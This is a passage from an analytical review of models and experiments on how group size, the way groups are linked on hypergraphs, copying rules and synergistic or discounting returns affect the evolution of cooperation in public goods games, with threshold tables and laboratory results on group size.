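Using the same R for all groups is odd when they differ in size. With two groups of ten and R = 5.82, a delegate who contributes 1 to the two-person committee gets 2.91 back, so she faces no dilemma there. Even including her contribution to the choir, she gets back 3.49 for the 2 she puts in. With five groups, the committee still returns 1.12 for each 1 she contributes, but her choir returns so little that she loses overall.

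Other models avoid this. Wang, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of cooperation promoted by higher-order strategy updates*, make R proportional to each group's size, so that r is the same in all of them. If we do the same with the choirs, the extra-group design needs the following R in the groups of ten:

| Number of groups of ten | Extra group, same R everywhere | Extra group, R proportional to size | Shared person |
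|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.82 | 9.23 | 10.47 |
| 5 | 5.62 | 6.51 | 6.87 |
| 10 | 5.98 | 5.98 | 6.15 |
| 20 | 6.59 | 5.78 | 5.83 |

The two versions give the same result for ten groups, where the committee also has ten members. For two groups, most of the extra group's lead disappears, so that lead came mainly from giving two delegates a very profitable game. But the extra group now keeps a narrow lead at twenty groups, because its larger committee gets a larger R. The shared person is ahead again by 100 groups, at 5.57 against 6.22. So the crossover at "as many groups as members" depends on the assumption of a single R as much as on the two designs.

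Adding up payoffs also favours well-connected people, since delegates and shared persons play more games than anyone else. For linked stars on which everyone hosts a game, Wang and Su find that R* under death-birth updating falls to 1 if players add up their payoffs, compared with about 1.8 for two stars if they average them.

### What happens when the groups grow

To see whether larger groups make cooperation easier or harder, we have to keep the design fixed and change the group size. The comparisons so far can't show this because they compare two ways of linking groups of a given size, and neither can the comparison that Guo and colleagues found surprising. The table varies the group size for two groups, again with the same R everywhere.

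| Group size (g) | R* with an extra group | r* with an extra group | R* with a shared person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.60 | 0.80 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.20 | 0.73 | 3.37 |
| 10 | 5.82 | 0.58 | 10.47 |
| 100 | 50.9 | 0.51 | 100.5 |

Larger groups need a higher R in both designs. In a very large well-mixed population, R* would equal the group size. Linking two groups through a shared person does not improve on that, but linking them through an extra group makes R* rise about half as fast with group size. The same holds for more groups. With ten groups linked through an extra group, R* is 2.44 for pairs, 5.98 for groups of ten and 48.7 for groups of a hundred.

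The conclusion reverses when we use the return per member, as it did on other networks. The extra-group threshold in r falls from 0.80 to 0.51, so larger groups would be better for cooperation if r stayed constant as they grew.

A rough calculation shows where the factor of one half comes from. Take c = 1 and suppose that two large groups have each settled on one strategy, so that members of the cooperative group earn about R − 1 and members of the other earn nothing. A strategy can cross over only when one delegate copies the other:

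- When the defecting delegate copies someone, the cooperating delegate is much richer than the alternatives, which makes a crossing towards cooperation more likely.
- When the cooperating delegate copies someone, the defecting delegate is much poorer than the alternatives, which makes a crossing towards defection less likely.

Each of these is worth about R to cooperators. But a strategy that has crossed still has to spread through a whole group, where cooperators always earn 1 less than defectors. This gap adds up to about g over the roughly g steps of a takeover. Cooperation therefore has the advantage if 2R > g, or R > g/2.

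This also shows why the size penalty remains when groups are linked. Linking lets a cooperative group benefit from being richer than its neighbour, and that benefit doesn't depend on group size, while the handicap inside the group does.

In the table, the population grows along with group size, since two groups of a hundred make a larger population than two pairs. Smaller groups still do better when the population is fixed at 100. With an extra group as the link, R* is 2.63 for fifty pairs, 5.98 for ten groups of ten and 25.9 for two groups of fifty. The fifty pairs do best even though their delegates form a linking group of fifty.

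Guo and colleagues conclude that higher-order links make cooperation in large groups possible. This is right for a group that would otherwise be isolated, because no R is sufficient without the links and a finite R is sufficient with them. But the required R can be high. Two linked groups of a hundred need each contribution to produce more than fifty times its cost.

### Other models of linked groups

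Communities connected by occasional visits show a similar size effect. *The rules of multiplayer cooperation in networks of communities* (Pires and Broom, 2024) models equal communities on a network of places. People spend nearly all their time at home but sometimes visit a neighbouring place, and they play with whoever is there. In the limit of very rare visits, only the size and number of communities affect the outcome, not the shape of the network. Cooperation can evolve in public goods games at any community size if the reward is high enough relative to the cost, but it does best with many small communities.

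That seems to contradict Guo and colleagues, who found that the way groups are linked can nearly double the threshold. I think the results differ mostly because the links differ in strength. A shared person belongs to both groups all the time, which is a far stronger link than a rare visit.

Pires and Broom also studied a game in which people divide an existing resource instead of producing one. Cooperators share it evenly and defectors fight over it. The results were mixed but tended to favour cooperation in larger communities, so the advantage of small communities for cooperation in public goods games does not hold for every game.

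The most recent test of the two linking designs found that groups of intermediate size did best. In *When groups attract*, Wang, Yi and colleagues (2026) joined groups through a shared person or a shared group, much as Guo and colleagues did. But they allowed strategies to mutate, so they measured the average share of cooperators over time instead of a fixation probability. With many groups, cooperation was most common in groups of seven in the shared-person design and groups of five in the shared-group design.

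Wang and colleagues set R equal to the average group size, so groups of twenty had roughly four times the R of groups of five and still cooperated less. In Guo and colleagues' model, a constant r is enough to favour larger groups. Wang and colleagues also state, as a well-known fact, that a larger group generally needs a greater R. Another difference between the models could explain the disagreement about constant r. In Wang and colleagues' model, people choose a group to learn from before they choose a person in it, and they can copy each other's way of choosing as well as each other's strategy.

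## Does the way players copy one another change the effect of group size?

Most of the thresholds so far assume death-birth updating, in which a player copies one of her neighbours and is more likely to copy a successful one. On a hypergraph, she could also look for a successful group first and then copy someone in it. The copying rule matters most in large groups. Under one rule, the R that cooperators need almost stops rising as groups grow, while under others the network doesn't help cooperators.

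### Five copying rules

Wang and colleagues (2025) derived thresholds for five copying rules. Under each rule, a randomly chosen player picks one of her groups and then a person in that group. Depending on the rule, she may make each choice at random or with probability proportional to fitness. A group's fitness is the average fitness of its members, so it includes what they earn in their other groups.

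The last column of the table gives simplified formulas for a very large population in which everyone belongs to d groups of g people and no two people share more than one group.

| Rule | Choice of group | Choice of person | r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher-order death-birth | favours success | favours success | d/(d + 1) |
| Higher-order imitation | favours success | favours success, and she may pick herself | d(g + 1)/(dg + d + g − 1) |
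| Group mutual comparison | favours success | random | d/(d + g − 1) |
| Group inner comparison | random | favours success, and she may pick herself | 1 |
| Higher-order pair comparison | random | random, then she compares that person's fitness with her own | 1 |

The first threshold is the same as Guo and colleagues'. When all groups are the same size, picking a successful group and then a successful member amounts to picking a successful neighbour directly.

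The two steps, choosing a group and then choosing a person in it to copy, usually have opposite effects on cooperation. Suppose a defector belongs to two groups of four, with R = 2.5, c = 1 and a selection strength of 0.01. In the first group the other three members all cooperate, and in the second only one of them does. Ignoring what people earn elsewhere, the average payoff is 1.125 in the first group and 0.375 in the second. If she picks both group and person at random, she copies a cooperator 66.7% of the time. Favouring the more successful group raises this to 66.8%, because that group has more cooperators. Favouring the more successful person lowers it to 66.6%, because the defectors in the second group earn 1 more than the cooperator. The changes are tiny because selection is weak.

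### Rules that ignore how well groups do

Group inner comparison and higher-order pair comparison both pick the group at random, and they share a threshold. In a finite population with equal groups and equal memberships, it is

r* = (N − 1)/(N − g),

which is the well-mixed threshold divided by g. It is always above 1, so evolution favours cooperation only when R is larger than the group and contributing already pays for itself. Under these rules, cooperators on a hypergraph do no better than cooperators in random groups.

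This is because a cooperator's rivals all come from her own group. Suppose c = 1 and a cooperator and a defector in the same group are competing to be copied. Both get the same share of that group's pot, so contributing to it costs the cooperator 1 and gives her no advantage over the defector. She also contributes to d − 1 other groups, each of which returns R/g to her. Across those other groups, clustering adds on average one contribution in total from a cooperating neighbour, worth another R/g to her. Her total advantage is dR/g and her total cost is d, so she earns more than the defector only if R > g.

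Under death-birth updating, a contributor competes with other players to be copied. Many of these rivals belong to the copier's other groups and get nothing from her contribution, so the threshold for cooperation is lower.

These formulas are approximate, and exact calculations show a few exceptions. Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 12,082 hypergraphs of six to eight people. When players picked a group at random and were then more likely to copy its more successful members, the threshold fell below r = 1 in 0.02% of the hypergraphs (two or three of them).

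### A threshold that levels off

Group mutual comparison, in which a player picks a successful group and copies anyone in it, gives the lowest thresholds of the five rules. In a very large population without overlap, r* = d/(d + g − 1). Multiplying by g gives the threshold for R:

R* = gd/(g + d − 1).

This rises with group size but never passes d, the number of groups each person belongs to. The table uses three groups per person.

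| Group size (g) | R*, group mutual comparison | r*, group mutual comparison | R*, death-birth | R*, rules that ignore group success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 3 | 4 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 7.5 | 10 |
| Very large | close to 3 | close to 0 | 0.75g | g |

Adding up what one cooperator does to her group's total payoff gives the same threshold. She pays d, one unit for each of her groups, and all of it comes out of this group's total because she is a member. Her contribution to this group's pot returns R to the members between them. Her contributions to the other d − 1 pots return R/g each to her, and the rest goes to people outside the group. The group's total therefore rises if

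R + (d − 1)R/g > d,

which rearranges to the formula above.

The second term on the left shrinks as groups grow, so larger groups need a somewhat higher R. Once that term has almost vanished, the condition is just R > d. The group receives all of R whether ten people share it or a thousand. Splitting it among more people makes no difference, because the copier compares whole groups and then treats their members alike. Under death-birth updating, the copier also compares individuals, so a contributor is at a disadvantage as her own share of the return shrinks.

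In groups of 1,000 with three groups per person, R* is 2.99, so evolution can favour contributing even when a contributor gets back only about 0.3% of each unit she puts in.

When players belong to more groups, cooperation needs a higher R in large groups. A player in ten groups contributes to ten pots, but a copier judges only one of those groups, so the required R approaches 10 as the groups grow.

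Whether larger groups help under this rule again depends on whether the unit is r or R. The 2025 paper uses r and reports that larger groups tend to promote cooperation. The 2024 preprint by Wang and colleagues has the same five rules but uses R, and reports that smaller groups make cooperation easier. Both are right, because with three groups per person, going from groups of two to groups of ten lowers r* from 0.75 to 0.25 but raises R* from 1.5 to 2.5.

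The ceiling also holds only when the population is much larger than the groups. With four groups per person and no overlap, the ceiling is 4 for very large populations. In a population of 100, the 2025 formula gives an R* of 4 for groups of ten but 9.1 for groups of twenty. It would be strange, though, to keep groups of twenty from overlapping among only 100 people. If the groups form at random, they overlap by chance, and the formula gives about 4.1 for groups of twenty, just above the ceiling.

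If the whole population is one group, players have no other group to compare it with. Group mutual comparison then amounts to copying people at random, so R has no effect.

### When people use different rules

The levelling-off disappears under higher-order imitation. This rule also favours successful groups, but its second step favours successful people, who are usually defectors within any group. With three groups per person, R* is 3.33 in groups of four and 7.86 in groups of ten. In very large groups it approaches 0.75g, as under death-birth updating.

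The same thing happens when people's copying rules evolve alongside their strategies, as in the 2026 paper by Wang and colleagues. The three rules favour successful groups, successful individuals or both. They find that the threshold with all three rules present equals the threshold when everyone favours both, which is a weighted average of the thresholds for favouring only groups and favouring only individuals. When groups have ten members and each person belongs to three groups, the threshold for favouring only individuals has 71% of the weight.

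Cooperators do come to prefer the copying rule that helps them, to some extent. On a network of history co-authors, cooperators who favoured successful groups made up 15.1% of the population, against 12.8% and 12.7% for cooperators with the other two rules. Cooperators still made up only about 41% of the population in all. Across 16,469 computer-generated hypergraphs, the group rule had only a marginal lead where it was the most common of the three, and in many others it fell well below a third of the population. So evolution doesn't reliably produce the copying rule that large groups would need.

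Some people may learn from their own rewards instead of copying anyone. In *Reinforcement Learning Can Be a Double-Edged Sword for Cooperation on Higher-Order Networks*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) simulated a mix of such learners and imitators on hypergraphs in which a few players belong to very many groups. Each imitator compares payoffs with another player and is more likely to copy her the more she earns. The players who learned from their own rewards reduced cooperation when the dilemma was mild and increased it when the dilemma was severe. Smaller groups were better for cooperation.

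That is the familiar result if R stays the same as groups grow. It would be more surprising at constant r, where most models on networks find that larger groups do at least as well.

### Whom to ask

A player may also know only a few of her neighbours' payoffs. *A unified framework for imitation dynamics on higher-order networks* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extends the earlier work on structure-aware imitation to this case. A player picks s of her groups at random, consults q people in each, and copies one of them with probability proportional to fitness, without judging the groups themselves.

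Lin and colleagues show that the numbers s and q affect the outcome only through what they call information diversity, the chance that two randomly chosen people among those she consulted come from different groups:

D = (sq − q)/(sq − 1).

For example, D is 4/5 with two people from each of three groups. Higher diversity always lowers the threshold. This has been proved for the linear game and for a very broad class of group dilemmas.

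Suppose everyone belongs to six groups of four, which gives each person 18 neighbours. Their formula for the linear game then gives these thresholds:

| Whom the player consults | D | R* |
|---|---|---|
| Two or three people from one group | 0 | 4 |
| Two people from each of two groups | 0.67 | 3.55 |
| All 18 neighbours | 0.88 | 3.43 |
| One person from each of two groups | 1 | 3.37 |

Cooperation does slightly better when players consult two people from different groups than when they consult all 18 neighbours, and much better than when they consult three people from the same group. As with group inner comparison, a cooperator's contribution benefits everyone in that group equally, so it gives her no advantage over them. People from other groups usually haven't gained from it.

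Consulting oneself as well makes things worse, because a player belongs to every group she samples and so adds nothing to the diversity.

In simulations on hypergraphs with uneven group sizes, consulting two people in each of two groups instead of two people in one group lowered the linear game's threshold by 11.6%. Consulting more groups also lowered the threshold on networks built from US Senate committees and from drug classifications.

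None of this makes the threshold level off, however. For any s and q, the formula puts R* between g(d − 1)/d and g. With three groups per person, R* is between 0.67g and g, so doubling the size of a large group roughly doubles the R it needs. Better sampling lowers death-birth updating's threshold of 0.75g by about a tenth at most. The threshold levels off only if players judge groups by their success and then do not favour the most successful people in them.

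### Do people copy successful groups?

Kido and Takezawa (2025), in *Empirical evidence for the spread of Cooperation through copying successful groups*, report that cooperation can spread when players copy successful groups. They ran two experiments that varied whether participants in a public goods game saw information about a more cooperative outside group. *Empirical evidence for the impact of payoff biased imitation*, an abstract on the same question, describes a similar design in which two groups each faced a collective problem and the less successful group could sometimes observe the other.

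Group mutual comparison is much harder for people than seeing one outside group do better. They have to rank all of their own groups by the members' total earnings, including earnings from other groups, and then ignore who earned the most in the best group.

The evidence on copying individuals is mixed. Wang and colleagues cite experiments by van den Berg, Molleman and Weissing in which some people learned from the most successful players and others followed the most common behavior.

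A small Japanese study gives a reason to doubt that people copy success at all. In the poster *ネットワーク囚人のジレンマにおける成功者模倣戦略と満足化戦略*, 髙橋 and 大坪 (2025) studied a networked prisoner's dilemma, a two-player relative of the public goods game. The most successful player's previous choice had no significant effect on people's next choice, but their own previous choice did, especially if it had earned a high payoff. 髙橋 and 大坪 interpret this as satisficing, which means sticking with whatever has worked well enough. Cooperation was far lower than in earlier studies, so the experiment is weak evidence about how people behave when cooperation is common.

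## What if each extra cooperator adds more than the last?

The thresholds above for the copying rules all apply to the linear game. But in many joint efforts, the value of a contribution depends on how many others contribute. *Evolving synergetic interactions* gives the example of cells that form an organism, which can do far more together than their exchanges in pairs would suggest. Each extra contribution can also add less than the last, as when a tenth person helps wash one car.

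Hauert, Michor, Nowak and Doebeli introduced the usual way of modelling this in 2006. The first contribution produces R times its cost, and each further contribution produces δ times as much as the one before. The game has synergy if δ is above 1 and discounting if δ is below 1. At δ = 1 it is the linear game. With n contributors, each of the g members receives

(Rc/g)(1 + δ + δ² + … + δ^(n−1)),

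and contributors pay c.

Vera is again in a group of five, with R = 3 and c = 1. In the linear game, she gets back 0.6 of her contribution, whatever the others do. With δ = 1.5, she gets back 0.6 if nobody else contributes, 0.9 if one other person does, 1.35 if two do and 3.04 if all four do. She therefore gains by contributing once at least two others do. With δ = 0.5, her return starts at 0.6 and halves with each additional contributor.

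In the linear game, Vera's contribution had the same effect as four separate gifts. Here it can't be split into separate gifts, because the size of each would depend on what third parties do. For example, a defector in a group of three gets R/3 from the first cooperating partner and Rδ/3 from the second. In two separate two-player games, the second cooperating partner would add as much as the first.

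### Starting cooperation and keeping it

In a large well-mixed population where a share x of the players cooperate, Llabrés and colleagues give cooperators' average lead over defectors as

c[(R/g)(1 + (δ − 1)x)^(g−1) − 1].

When cooperators are very rare, cooperating gives a higher payoff than defecting only if R > g, as in the linear game, because a lone cooperator's contribution is the first in her group and is not multiplied by δ. When nearly everyone cooperates, the condition is R > g/δ^(g−1), because a player's contribution comes on top of g − 1 others and is multiplied by δ^(g−1).

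With discounting, cooperation grows gradually as R rises. In groups of three with δ = 0.5, defectors take over if R is below 3, cooperators take over if it is above 12, and the two coexist in between. At R = 6 the population settles at 59% cooperators.

With synergy, a small increase in R can move a population from almost no cooperation to full cooperation. In groups of three with δ = 1.5, the outcome depends on the initial share of cooperators when R is between 1.33 and 3. At R = 2, cooperators take over if they start above 45% of the population and die out otherwise. Once R passes 3, even a population with very few cooperators moves to full cooperation.

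Larger groups always make it harder for a few cooperators to get started. But with synergy, cooperation becomes easier to maintain once groups are large enough, because δ^(g−1) eventually outgrows g. With δ = 1.5, full cooperation can sustain itself when R is above 1.33 in groups of two or three, and above 0.99 in groups of five.

The starting share that cooperators need to spread can therefore rise and then fall as groups grow. With R = 3 and δ = 1.5, the formula gives 20% in groups of four, 30% in groups of seven, 21% in groups of twenty and 12% in groups of fifty. In pairs, any number of cooperators is enough.

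### Groups of two and three on a hypergraph

These results assume random mixing. Sheng and colleagues studied the same game on hypergraphs where everyone belongs to d groups of the same size. They used death-birth updating and weak selection, assumed a large population, and added up each player's payoffs.

Their method tracks how often each mix of cooperators and defectors occurs within a group. When selection is weak, these frequencies settle much faster than the overall share of cooperators changes, so the share alone determines them. The method needs the frequency of every mix, not just the one extra cooperating neighbour that a cooperator has on average, because in a nonlinear game the total benefit depends on how cooperators are divided among groups. Three cooperators in one group and none in another produce a different total from one in the first and two in the second.

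From the mixes, Sheng and colleagues calculate the average change in the share of cooperators and its variance at each step, and from those the fixation probability. The thresholds for groups of two and three are

- groups of two: R* = 6d² / [(d + 1)(d(δ + 2) + δ − 1)]
- groups of three: R* = 36d²(2d − 1) / [(d + 1)(δ²(4d² + 3) + δ(8d² − 6) + 3(2d − 1)²)].

If everyone belongs to very many groups, the thresholds become 6/(δ + 2) for pairs and 18/(δ² + 2δ + 3) for groups of three. They are lower when everyone belongs to few groups. With δ = 1.5, the thresholds for pairs and groups of three are 1.71 and 2.18 in the limit of many groups, and 1.23 and 1.55 when everyone belongs to three groups.

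The method is approximate, but for the linear game its results agreed well with two million simulations per setting in populations of fewer than 100. Exact methods exist, but Sheng and colleagues point out that the computation they require grows so fast with group size that they become infeasible for groups of four or more.

They conclude that, for any δ and any number of groups per person, groups of three have a higher threshold than groups of two. Their own formulas give the opposite order when synergy is strong. In the limit, the thresholds for groups of two and three are 2 and 3 at δ = 1, 1.5 and 1.64 at δ = 2, and 1.2 and 1.0 at δ = 3. The order reverses at a δ of about 2.30, or about 2.24 if everyone belongs to three groups. They base the conclusion on a graph of several values of δ, and it may well hold for all of those, but it doesn't hold in general.

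### What happens in groups of more than three

Larger groups don't need such strong synergy for the order to reverse. For people in very many groups, Sheng and colleagues also give a condition that covers any group size. Applied to this game, it becomes

R* = g²(g + 1) / (2 Σ (g − n)δⁿ),

where n, the number of other contributors in the group, runs from 0 to g − 1. Groups with few other contributors get the most weight, because a takeover has to start from a single cooperator. The table shows the results.

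| δ | g = 2 | g = 3 | g = 5 | g = 10 | g = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.40 | 4.24 | 9.30 | 30.6 | 111 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 1.2 | 1.88 | 2.63 | 3.82 | 5.20 | 4.12 |
| 1.5 | 1.71 | 2.18 | 2.54 | 1.72 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 1.64 | 1.32 | 0.27 | under 0.01 |
| 3 | 1.20 | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.01 | under 0.01 |

With discounting, the threshold rises with group size even faster than in the linear game. With any amount of synergy, the threshold eventually falls as groups grow. If the synergy is mild, cooperation is hardest at an intermediate group size, about twelve for δ = 1.2 and five for δ = 1.5. At δ = 3 the threshold falls from the start, so cooperation is hardest in pairs.

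The right-hand side of the table is not very realistic. With δ = 1.5, the twentieth contribution is worth more than 2,000 times the first, and few real projects have returns that keep accelerating like that. Such large payoffs also make the assumption of weak selection less plausible.

R describes only the first contribution, so holding it constant lets the average contribution become more productive as the group grows, much as when R itself rises with group size. If we instead measure productivity as output per contribution when everyone contributes, the thresholds for δ = 1.5 are 2.14 in pairs, 3.45 in groups of three, 6.69 in groups of five and 19.5 in groups of ten. Larger groups need higher productivity, and more than in the linear game, because a few early cooperators in a large group get little of the output that full cooperation would bring.

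Sheng and colleagues also looked at nonlinear copying, where people favour the majority in a group slightly more than in proportion to its size. This conformity raises the threshold in groups of three, since a new strategy is nearly always in the minority. It has no effect in pairs, because a player has only one partner in each group to follow. A preference for novelty lowers the threshold.

### When nobody knows whether a group will click

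All the groups so far had the same δ. In *Evolutionary dynamics in stochastic nonlinear public goods games*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2024) give each group synergy with probability p and discounting otherwise. They compare this to basketball, where three stars who teamed up at the Miami Heat won two championships, while the four stars of the 2003–04 Los Angeles Lakers won none together.

In the main example on group size, R is 5, and each further contribution is worth 1.4 times the last in a synergistic group and 0.6 times the last in a discounting one. Players compare payoffs with one other player and tend to copy whoever earned more. Whether a group is synergistic is decided by chance each time a player collects a payoff, so players can't seek out synergistic groups.

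Their equation for a large well-mixed population gives the following starting shares when 30% of groups have synergy:

| Group size (g) | Share of cooperators needed at the start |
|---|---|
| 2 to 4 | any |
| 5 | 71% |
| 6 | 73% |
| 10 | 58% |
| 20 | 36% |
| 50 | 19% |

Medium-sized groups do worst. Small groups do well because R is larger than the group size, so there is hardly a dilemma. Large groups do better than medium-sized ones because the output of a synergistic group has no limit, while a discounting group never produces more than 2.5 times what the first contribution did, however many people contribute. Averaged over both kinds of group, four contributors produce less than they would in the linear game, and six produce more.

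If 60% of groups have synergy, the pattern is similar but milder, and the required share peaks at about 34% in groups of nine.

Zhu and colleagues found the same pattern on networks where each player hosts a game for her neighbours. But in groups of five with R = 4 and stronger nonlinearity, cooperation did worse on the network than in the well-mixed population when 20% or 30% of groups had synergy, and better when more did.

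### Pairs and threes in the same population

When people play in groups of several sizes, the benefits may accelerate in some and level off in others. Llabrés and colleagues analysed a well-mixed population that plays both two-player and three-player games, each with its own δ. The mixture behaves much like a single game if both games have synergy or both have discounting, but new outcomes can appear if one has synergy and the other discounting.

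Suppose R = 2.5, with δ = 0.5 in pairs and δ = 2 in groups of three. With pairs only, the population settles at 40% cooperators, because a second contribution adds too little. If 30% of interactions are in threes, cooperators take over from any starting point. If all interactions are in threes, cooperators need to start above about 10%. The mixture does better than either size alone because cooperators do better than defectors in pairs when cooperation is rare, and in threes once it is common.

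When only a few interactions have strong synergy, a population can also end up with few cooperators, depending on how many it starts with. With R = 2.1, δ = 0.5 in pairs and δ = 3 in the 10% of interactions that are in threes, cooperators take over if they start above 60% of the population. Otherwise they settle at 9%. Neither game produces both outcomes on its own.

Llabrés and colleagues then simulated 2,400 players on hypergraphs, with each player belonging to six pairs and two groups of three on average. When everyone belonged to the same number of groups, the results stayed close to the well-mixed ones. They attribute this to their copying rule, in which players compare themselves with one random groupmate. Under that rule, the network didn't help cooperators in the linear game either.

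With hubs, cooperation spread at a lower R, and at a still lower R if the players in the most pairs were also in the most groups of three. Cooperation also took over at a much lower R when the first 5% of cooperators were hubs than when they were the players in the fewest groups.

### A critical number of threes

The best-known result on mixed group sizes comes from *Explosive Cooperation in Social Dilemmas on Higher-Order Networks* (Civilini, Sadekar and colleagues, 2024). The paper extends a two-player prisoner's dilemma to three players by choosing the payoffs for each combination of strategies, instead of using a public goods game with a shared pot. In pairs, cooperating always earns 0.1 less than defecting. In groups of three, cooperating also earns 0.1 less if both partners cooperate or neither does, but in the main case it earns 0.5 more if exactly one partner cooperates.

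They placed 1,500 players in random pairs and threes, about twenty games each, and varied the share of interactions that were in threes. Below one third, defectors always took over. Above one third, a second outcome became possible in which at least half the players cooperate, if enough of them cooperate at the start. This critical mass shrinks as threes become more common. In theory, it is 30% when threes make up 40% of interactions, 21% when they make up half, and 9% when there are no pairs.

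Civilini and colleagues conclude that group interactions offer a new explanation for why cooperation survives. The explanation depends heavily on the bonus for being the second cooperator. If cooperating in that position had the same payoff as defecting, their formula would put the critical share of threes at 200%, so no number of threes would be enough. Population structure matters too, because they did not find two alternative outcomes on regular lattices.

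Villegas and Meloni (2026), in *Directed percolation in higher-order social dilemmas*, challenge the idea that the sudden jump and the critical mass require group interactions. In their model, every event involves at most two things, each a player or a short-lived memory of an earlier encounter. For example, a meeting between two cooperators leaves a memory that can later turn a defector into a cooperator. With suitably chosen rates, the model reproduced both effects.

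So a sudden jump in cooperation does not prove that people interact in groups. But the memories have much the same effect as a third player, since they make one person's choice depend on what two others did together. Without memories, a two-player game with the same payoffs still ends in defection.

Villegas and Meloni also tested a triangular lattice where the second cooperator in a group of three earns 0.25 less than a defector would. Cooperators then survived only if a lone cooperator earned at least 0.26, compared with 0.04 in pairs. With that one payoff changed, moving from pairs to groups of three hurts cooperation.

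In all of these models, a player makes the same choice in every group. In *Drivers of cooperation in social dilemmas on higher-order networks*, Sadekar, Civilini and colleagues (2025) let players behave differently in groups of different sizes. They find that this can raise cooperation beyond what a single strategy allows, and that cooperation depends strongly on whether the smaller groups are nested inside the larger ones.

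## What do people do when their group gets larger?

In the models above, researchers choose the rules by which players change strategy, whereas experiments show what people do when they face similar payoffs. In most experiments, each member of a group receives some tokens, say 50, and divides them between a private account, where a token earns her one cent, and a group account, where it earns every member r cents. Because r is below 1 and R above 1, players face the usual dilemma. The same group usually plays for ten rounds.

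### The same return for every member

Isaac and Walker (1988), in *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision*, varied group size and r separately, using groups of four and ten and r values of 0.3 and 0.75. When r was 0.3, groups of four contributed 13% of their tokens on average and groups of ten contributed 29%. When r was 0.75, groups of four contributed 50% and groups of ten contributed 46%, a difference that could easily be chance. They found no sign that adding people reduces contributions by itself. Larger groups contributed clearly less only when r was also lower, as with groups of ten at 0.3 compared with groups of four at 0.75.

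In *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods*, Isaac, Walker and Williams (1994) went beyond groups of ten to test groups of 40 and 100, with 1,908 students in all. Their laboratories were too small for such groups, so most students logged in from campus computers over several days and earned up to three points on their course grade instead of cash. Anyone who missed a round counted as contributing nothing. At r = 0.3, the large groups contributed about 40% of their tokens, roughly twice as much as the small ones. At r = 0.75, size made no difference. Three groups of 40 who played for cash in a single session contributed more than those who played for grade points, so the type of reward doesn't explain the large groups' high contributions.

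The effect also appears outside universities. Diederich, Goeschl and Waichman (2016), in *Group size and the (in)efficiency of pure public good provision*, recruited 1,110 people from the general population to play online in groups of 10, 40 and 100, with r again at 0.3. They report that making a group ten times as large raised efficiency by 10%. Participants expected more free-riders in larger groups, but the share of free-riders was the same at every size, and the gain came from contributors giving more.

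When the return is high, very small groups can contribute more than larger ones. Nosenzo, Quercia and Sefton (2013) tested 364 students in groups of two to eight in *Cooperation in Small Groups*. With a return of r = 0.3, groups of eight again contributed more than groups of four. With r = 0.75, pairs contributed the most and groups of eight the least.

In *The Logic of Collective Action Revisited*, Weimann, Brosig-Koch and colleagues tested groups of up to 100 people with returns as low as 0.02. They linked four German laboratories over the internet and recruited 5,160 participants. At r = 0.02, someone who gives a euro gets two cents back, which is the situation Olson thought hopeless. These groups still contributed 26% to 32% of their money in the first round, but only about 3% by the tenth.

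| Experiment | Return per member (r) | Group sizes | Average contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isaac and Walker | 0.3 | 4, 10 | 13%, 29% |
| Isaac and Walker | 0.75 | 4, 10 | 50%, 46% |
| Isaac and colleagues | 0.3 | 4, 10, 40, 100 | 18%, 26%, 44%, 40% |
| Isaac and colleagues | 0.75 | 4, 10, 40, 100 | 43%, 44%, 39%, 38% |
| Nosenzo and colleagues | 0.3 | 4, 8 | 11%, 23% |
| Nosenzo and colleagues | 0.75 | 2, 3, 4, 8 | 72%, 55%, 65%, 49% |
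| Weimann and colleagues | 0.04 | 30, 40, 60, 100 | 10%, 16%, 20%, 23% |
| Weimann and colleagues | 0.06 | 20, 30, 40, 60 | 12%, 20%, 19%, 26% |

Larger groups contribute more when r is low, and about the same or less when r is high. Nosenzo and colleagues explain this with two opposing effects. A contribution does more good in a larger group, which encourages people to start contributing, but larger groups find it harder to keep cooperation going. At r = 0.75, groups of every size began by contributing 71% to 77% of their tokens, so larger groups had little room to start higher. Pairs then kept contributing until the last round, while contributions in larger groups fell.

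Contributions may decline for the same reason that reciprocity is difficult in large groups. Many people contribute only as long as others do. If one person in ten never contributes, 19% of pairs contain at least one such person, compared with 57% of groups of eight.

### The same total return

Some groups of different sizes happened to have the same R, so the same data also show what happens when group size changes but R doesn't. For example, groups of four at r = 0.75 and groups of ten at r = 0.3 both have R = 3. The next table lists such pairs, including a 2007 experiment by Carpenter, which Nosenzo and colleagues reanalysed, with groups of five and ten that changed members every round.

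| R | Experiment | Smaller groups | Larger groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Isaac and Walker | 50% in groups of 4 | 29% in groups of 10 |
| 3 | Isaac and colleagues | 43% in groups of 4 | 26% in groups of 10 |
| 3.75 | Carpenter | 50% in groups of 5 | 54% in groups of 10 |
| 2 | Weimann and colleagues | 27% in groups of 8 | 13% in groups of 100 |
| 1.2 | Weimann and colleagues | 12% in groups of 20 | 11% in groups of 60 |
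| 2.4 | Weimann and colleagues | 19% in groups of 40 | 20% in groups of 60 |
| 3.6 | Weimann and colleagues | 26% in groups of 30 | 26% in groups of 60 |
| 30 | Isaac and colleagues | 39% in groups of 40 | 40% in groups of 100 |

Larger groups never do clearly better in these comparisons. They do much worse in three of the four that start from a group of eight or fewer, and about the same when both groups are large. Groups of 100 may still be at some disadvantage, because they contributed less with R = 2 than the 20% that groups of 30 contributed with R = 1.8.

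The ratio of the others' gain to the contributor's loss accounts for much of this. When a player contributes one token, the others together gain r(g − 1) and she loses 1 − r. With r = 0.3, the ratio is 1.3 in a group of four and 42 in a group of 100. With R = 3, it is 9 in a group of four, 3.9 in a group of ten and 3.1 in a group of 100. So the ratio keeps rising with group size at constant r, but at constant R it drops quickly and then levels off near R.

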